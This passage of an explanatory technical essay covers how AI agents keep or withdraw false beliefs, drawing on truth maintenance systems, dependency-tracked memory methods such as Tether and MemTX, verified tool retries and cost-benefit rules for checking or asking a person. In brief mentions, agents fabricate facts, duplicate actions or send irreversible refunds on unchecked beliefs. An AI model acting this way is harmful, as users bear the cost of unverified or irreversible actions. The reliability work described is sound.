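The annotator was itself a language model, with a separate copy of Claude annotating each run. Nobody measured how often people would agree with its judgements about evidence and responses. In 59% of the Who&When runs, it placed the start of the error within one step of the decisive mistake that people had marked. Each copy read the whole run, including the ending, before it filled in the form, and contrary evidence is easier to recognise in hindsight. The runs were not a random sample, and only 10 of the 95 errors began with a misread or ignored observation. Most began with a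 bad decision or a fabricated fact, so the study is about how false beliefs survive, whatever their origin.

Because the sample contains only failed runs, it can't give a failure rate. This also makes the zero in the last row much less surprising, since a run in which the agents fully removed the error might have succeeded and been left out. In 11 runs, the annotator placed the origin of the failure later than the mistake that people had marked. In most of these, the agents had repaired the marked mistake and then failed because of a different one. Agents can therefore correct some errors, and the sample is more useful for showing how their other responses fell short.

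### Why flagging an error does not correct it

In a typical case, the agent in charge noticed that the group was stuck in a loop and wrote a new plan. The plan changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the loop, so the loop came back in another form. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring a saved copy of the agent's state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, and the agent would have repeated it.

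Suppose the building program receives a false smoke report from a storeroom. It writes "fire in the storeroom" in its daily summary and adds a task to reorder the stock. An engineer then finds the fault and deletes the reading. The summary and the task remain, and neither mentions the detector. The program may read the summary a week later as new evidence of a fire.

Suppose now that the program does know which stored conclusions to reconsider. It still has to replace them with correct ones. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MemShift*, measured these two steps separately with an assistant that stores conclusions about a simulated person's records, such as a list of important contacts. The person defines "important" by a rule, for example a minimum number of meetings in a given period, and later changes the rule. Let m be the share of outdated conclusions that the assistant fails to notice,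 r the share of those it works out again that are then right, and a the share of the others that are right anyway. Its accuracy on the outdated conclusions is

(1 − m)r + ma

An assistant that notices every change scores r, and one that notices no changes scores a. One version of the assistant never noticed the change and was right on 7.5% of the affected items. Another noticed nearly every change and asked its language model to work out the items again, but was right on only 6.7%. Detection didn't improve accuracy because the repair was so poor.

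Ordinary code recalculated at least 91% of the values correctly. The four open-weight models in the study got at most 25% right, but they did much better when they wrote a program to do the calculation. They struggled partly because they saw only a selection of the records, and a Claude model that saw every relevant record came close to the exact calculation. The values had to be recalculated because a definition had changed, but an assistant that withdraws a false observation has to do the same recalculation.

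### Truth maintenance

In the 1970s, AI researchers developed a method for finding everything that depends on a withdrawn belief. *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) described programs that record a justification for each belief. When a program withdraws a hypothesis, it uses these records to update the beliefs that depended on it. It can also trace any belief back to the assumptions behind it. Doyle (1983) preferred the name "reason maintenance", which he called less deceptive. Such a program tracks the reasons for its beliefs but cannot check whether the observations they rest on are true.

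To withdraw an observation, the program takes these steps:

1. Mark the observation as no longer believed.
2. Cancel every justification that uses it.
3. Withdraw each conclusion that has no justification left.
4. Treat those conclusions in the same way, and continue until nothing changes.

Suppose the building program has two observations. A detector reports smoke in the storeroom (observation 1), and the entry log shows two people in the building (observation 2). The program has drawn four conclusions from them.

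| Conclusion | Justification | Observations it rests on | After observation 1 is withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. The storeroom is on fire | Observation 1 | {1} | Withdrawn |
| B. The stock is ruined | A | {1} | Withdrawn |
| C. Two people are in danger | A and observation 2 together | {1, 2} | Withdrawn |
| D. The exits must stay unlocked | Either A or observation 2 | {1} or {2} | Kept |

The engineer finds that the detector is faulty, and the program withdraws observation 1. Conclusion A loses its only justification, so the program withdraws A and also B, which depended on it. It withdraws C too, because C needed both A and the entry log. D loses one justification but keeps the other, because the program leaves the exits unlocked whenever people are inside. If the program had deleted everything that mentioned the fire, it would have locked those people in.

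Withdrawing A leaves the program with no information from that detector, so the probability of a fire should return to what the remaining evidence supports, here the prior of 1 in 1,000. The program should not conclude that there is no fire. Truth maintenance removes the reading and recalculates, so it can restore that probability even if the program had wrongly set it to 1, which no later evidence could lower.

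The chain of reasons has to end in observations. If the program had used its own summary as a second justification for A, the summary and A would still support each other after the detector's report was removed. Doyle's programs therefore maintain what he calls a "well founded" set of beliefs, in which circular support does not count.

de Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, proposed storing the third column of the table directly. Each belief carries a label that lists every set of assumptions sufficient to support it. To see what survives without observation 1, the program only has to look for sets that don't contain it, so it doesn't need to work through the chain again.

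The labels also help when two observations conflict. Suppose a camera shows a clear, empty storeroom while the detector reports smoke. The program records the pair as a "nogood", de Kleer's term for a combination that cannot all be true. It drops only the conclusions that depend on both observations, and it can keep working out what follows from each until something settles the question. An earlier system that kept only one consistent set of beliefs at a time had to choose between the two immediately.

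A nogood narrows the search for the wrong observation but does not identify it. De Kleer had used this idea in a program that diagnosed electronic circuits. The program predicted the measurements by assuming that every component worked. When a prediction failed, at least one of the components it depended on had to be faulty. The best next measurement was the one that revealed most about the components still in doubt. A designer could treat sensors the same way by labelling each conclusion with the assumption that its sensor works.

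### Recording reasons in a language-model agent's memory

In these older systems, the program that drew a conclusion also supplied its justification. A language model usually gives only the conclusion, in ordinary text, and any reasoning it writes down may leave out what the answer depended on. Summaries make these dependencies harder to trace because they merge many observations into one sentence. Because an agent reads only part of its memory at a time, it may never see a failed premise alongside the conclusion that depends on it.

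In 2026, several groups tried to supply the missing records. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative test. Its agents publish software and other products, and remember which ones have passed a check. In one case, a library passed because it used a certain model, and the model passed because its signing key was valid. Many conversations later, the user mentions that someone has revoked the key. The user names only the key, so an agent that later reads "the library passed" has no reason to doubt it.

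The Tether method adds a field to each stored result that lists the exact versions of the items it depends on. A language model fills in this field when it records the result. Before the agent reads its memory, ordinary code follows these links through the whole store. If something a result depends on has failed or has a newer version, the agent sees the result marked "not established" and can check it again.

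In simulated histories, agents with a plain memory of facts published 62% of the products whose fault lay further up the chain. With Tether, they published 0.3% and made 37% fewer checks than an agent that checked everything. When the models that wrote and read the plain memory could see all of it, agents still published 25% of those products.

Tether works only if the links exist. In a smaller test, the researchers sometimes stated the dependencies in one conversation and ran the check in another.

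| When the dependencies were stated | Links recorded | Faulty products published, plain memory | Faulty products published, Tether |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the check | 100% | 57.5% | 0.6% |
| Before it | 84% | 58.9% | 9.4% |
| After it | 66% | 62.5% | 22.1% |

Agents published 1 of 370 faulty products when the chain was complete and 40 of 81 when a link was missing. A weaker language model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, also left many failures and dependencies unrecorded, and agents using it with Tether published 30% of the products with a fault further up the chain.

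A much cruder method worked without the links by marking every result older than the latest failure as not established. It was as safe as Tether in the main test, though it required 32% more checks, and in the smaller test it let through none of the 451 faulty products. A designer who can't rely on complete links can use this method whenever repeating checks is practical.

*MemoRepair* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that not only withdraws everything derived from a bad source but also builds replacements, releasing only those that pass validation. After a source had changed, six existing memory systems left 69.8% to 94.3% of the affected items in use. MemoRepair left none, but its design guarantees this if the record of dependencies is complete. When the researchers randomly deleted 1% of the links in that record, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in use, and with 5%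 deleted, 61.8% did.

Such a small gap does so much damage because an item escapes if any link between it and the bad source is missing. If each item depended on a single chain of 20 links, the chance of at least one missing link would be

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

and 64% with 5% of the links missing, close to the measured figures. Rebuilding was also much harder than withdrawing. Depending on the task and the kind of change, MemoRepair produced valid replacements for only 5% to 45% of the items it tried to repair, and the rest stayed out of use.

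Other projects leave the problem of finding the links partly open. *PACMI* (2026) is presented as truth maintenance for an agent's natural-language memory, but its tests use links supplied by annotation. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) finds every claim recorded as depending on a withdrawn premise and preserves the others. *TRACE* (2026) uses a language model to look for earlier statements that a new observation may have undermined, then to examine each candidate more closely. For example, a confirmed change of destination can invalidate a travel plan, but a conversation about trains does not. This method can find unrecorded links, but both steps rely on a model's judgement and may miss some.

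*MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that separates recording an observation from accepting it as a belief, and blocks irreversible actions while relevant entries are still provisional. When the system later withdraws a belief, it also withdraws or quarantines whatever the agent derived from it. It reverses actions where it can, but if the agent has already sent an irreversible refund, it can only log the damage. In tests that its designers built around the failures it targets, it was the only one of nine methods that allowed no harmful actions with any of five language models.

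MemTX still privileges some inputs. It normally requires the agent to be at least 60% confident in an entry, but waives this requirement for sources with very high authority, such as user input and trusted tools. When two entries conflict, the one from the source with more authority generally wins. A wrong reading from a sensor the designers trust could therefore displace a correct reading from one they trust less.

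### Checking before repeating an action

An error message is also an observation, and it can be wrong. Suppose an agent asks a service to send a customer a welcome message. The service sends it, but the confirmation arrives too late and the agent receives a "timed out" error. If the agent concludes that the message wasn't sent, it will send it again.

The agent should check the state of the world before repeating an action. For example, it should resend a message only if it finds that the first one did not go out. If it can't tell, it should wait and check again. Each request can also carry an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the service recognise and ignore repeated requests.

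*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana) describes an August 2026 test of this in a simulated office. Agents built on Gemini Flash-Lite either activated a customer's account and sent a welcome message, or recorded an invoice. In half of the 300 runs, the agents retried without checking. At the highest of three fault levels, these agents duplicated an action in 72% of the customer runs and 76% of the invoice runs, compared with 20% for each task when agents checked first.

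The completion rate for the customer task also rose from 64% to 100% at that level. The paper describes the reduction in duplicates as significant in every setting, but only four of the six comparisons in its table have p-values below the usual 0.05 threshold. The agents that retried blindly were also told not to use idempotency keys, so the comparison changed two things at once.

A separate test on the customer task suggests that the check mattered more than the retry:

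| Policy | Task completed | Duplicated actions |
|---|---|---|
| Retry without checking | 58% | 42% |
| Check, but never retry | 80% | 20% |
| Check, then retry if needed | 72% | 28% |

The difference between the last two rows is small and may be due to chance, but it is still a reason for caution because each retry could duplicate an action. Checking can also fail if the agent reads an outdated copy of the database, because it will conclude that the message never went out and send a second one.

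### When a check is worth its cost

An agent can't check everything, so it needs a rule. Let p be the probability that an observation is wrong, L the loss if the agent acts on it anyway, and d the share of errors that a check catches. The check costs c. It also raises a false alarm on a share f of correct observations, each of which costs k. The average gain from checking is

pdL − c − (1 − p)fk

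With a 2% chance of error, a loss of 1,000, and a check that costs 5, catches half the errors and has a 5% false-alarm rate costing 40 each time, this is

0.02 × 0.5 × 1,000 − 5 − 0.98 × 0.05 × 40 = 10 − 5 − 1.96 ≈ 3

The check is barely worth making. It would not be worth making if it caught fewer than about 35% of the errors this system actually encounters, and a second call to the same broken tool may catch none of them.

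The probability of error matters just as much. At 1%, the same check loses about 2, and at 4% it gains about 13. Even incomplete records of what a belief depends on help here, because once a source has failed, the agent can raise p for everything that depends on it and focus its checks there, as agents did with Tether.

To decide whether to act, the agent must also consider the action's value. Suppose a correct action is worth 40 and declining is worth 0. A false alarm then loses 40, because the agent gives up an action it should have taken. Suppose the agent can also ask a person, which subtracts 25, and that the person catches 95% of errors and raises no false alarms. The table gives the average value of each choice, with the best in bold.

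| Loss if the observation is wrong | Act at once | Check, act if there is no alarm | Ask a person | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | **37.2** | 31.2 | 14.1 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 19.2 | **22.2** | 13.2 | 0 |
| 10,000 | −160.8 | −67.8 | **4.2** | 0 |
| 100,000 | −1,960.8 | −967.8 | −85.8 | **0** |

Checking is the best choice for losses between about 700 and 2,000. With a loss of 100, checking has no value because it can't change the decision. The agent would be right to act even after an alarm, since only 17% of alarms would be correct and acting would still be worth about 16 on average.

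With a loss of 10,000, the formula gives a gain of 93 from checking, but the table shows that checking and then acting is a bad choice. The formula only compares acting after a check with acting without one. The check misses half of the errors, and the average loss from those alone is 100, more than the action is worth. An agent may therefore still have good reason not to act on an observation that has passed the check.

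### When an action cannot be undone

L depends on whether the agent can reverse its action. Suppose the building program orders replacement stock for 1,000 but can cancel the order the next day for a fee of 100. A mistake then costs 100 if the program discovers it in time, so it can place the order at once and check afterwards. If the supplier doesn't accept cancellations, the program has to check before it orders.

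For very large losses, the average is a less reliable guide. An operator that can survive a loss of 1,000 many times may not survive a single loss of 100,000, and would then have no chance to make it up through later gains. The estimate of p is also least reliable in these cases, because rare errors leave few examples to learn from. For such actions, a designer can always require the agent to get a person's approval, whatever the result of its own calculation. That person needs a way to check the agent's summary independently, such as calling someone near the storeroom.

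Declining to act is also not always worth 0. If the building program ignores a smoke report because it might be false, the calculation should include the possible loss from a real fire. The program should look for a step that does little harm if the report is false and is useful if it is true, such as sounding an alarm before releasing gas to put out the fire.

Neither asking nor declining is possible unless the designers provide for it, as the early version of Opus 4.6 found in Anthropic's 2026 incidents.
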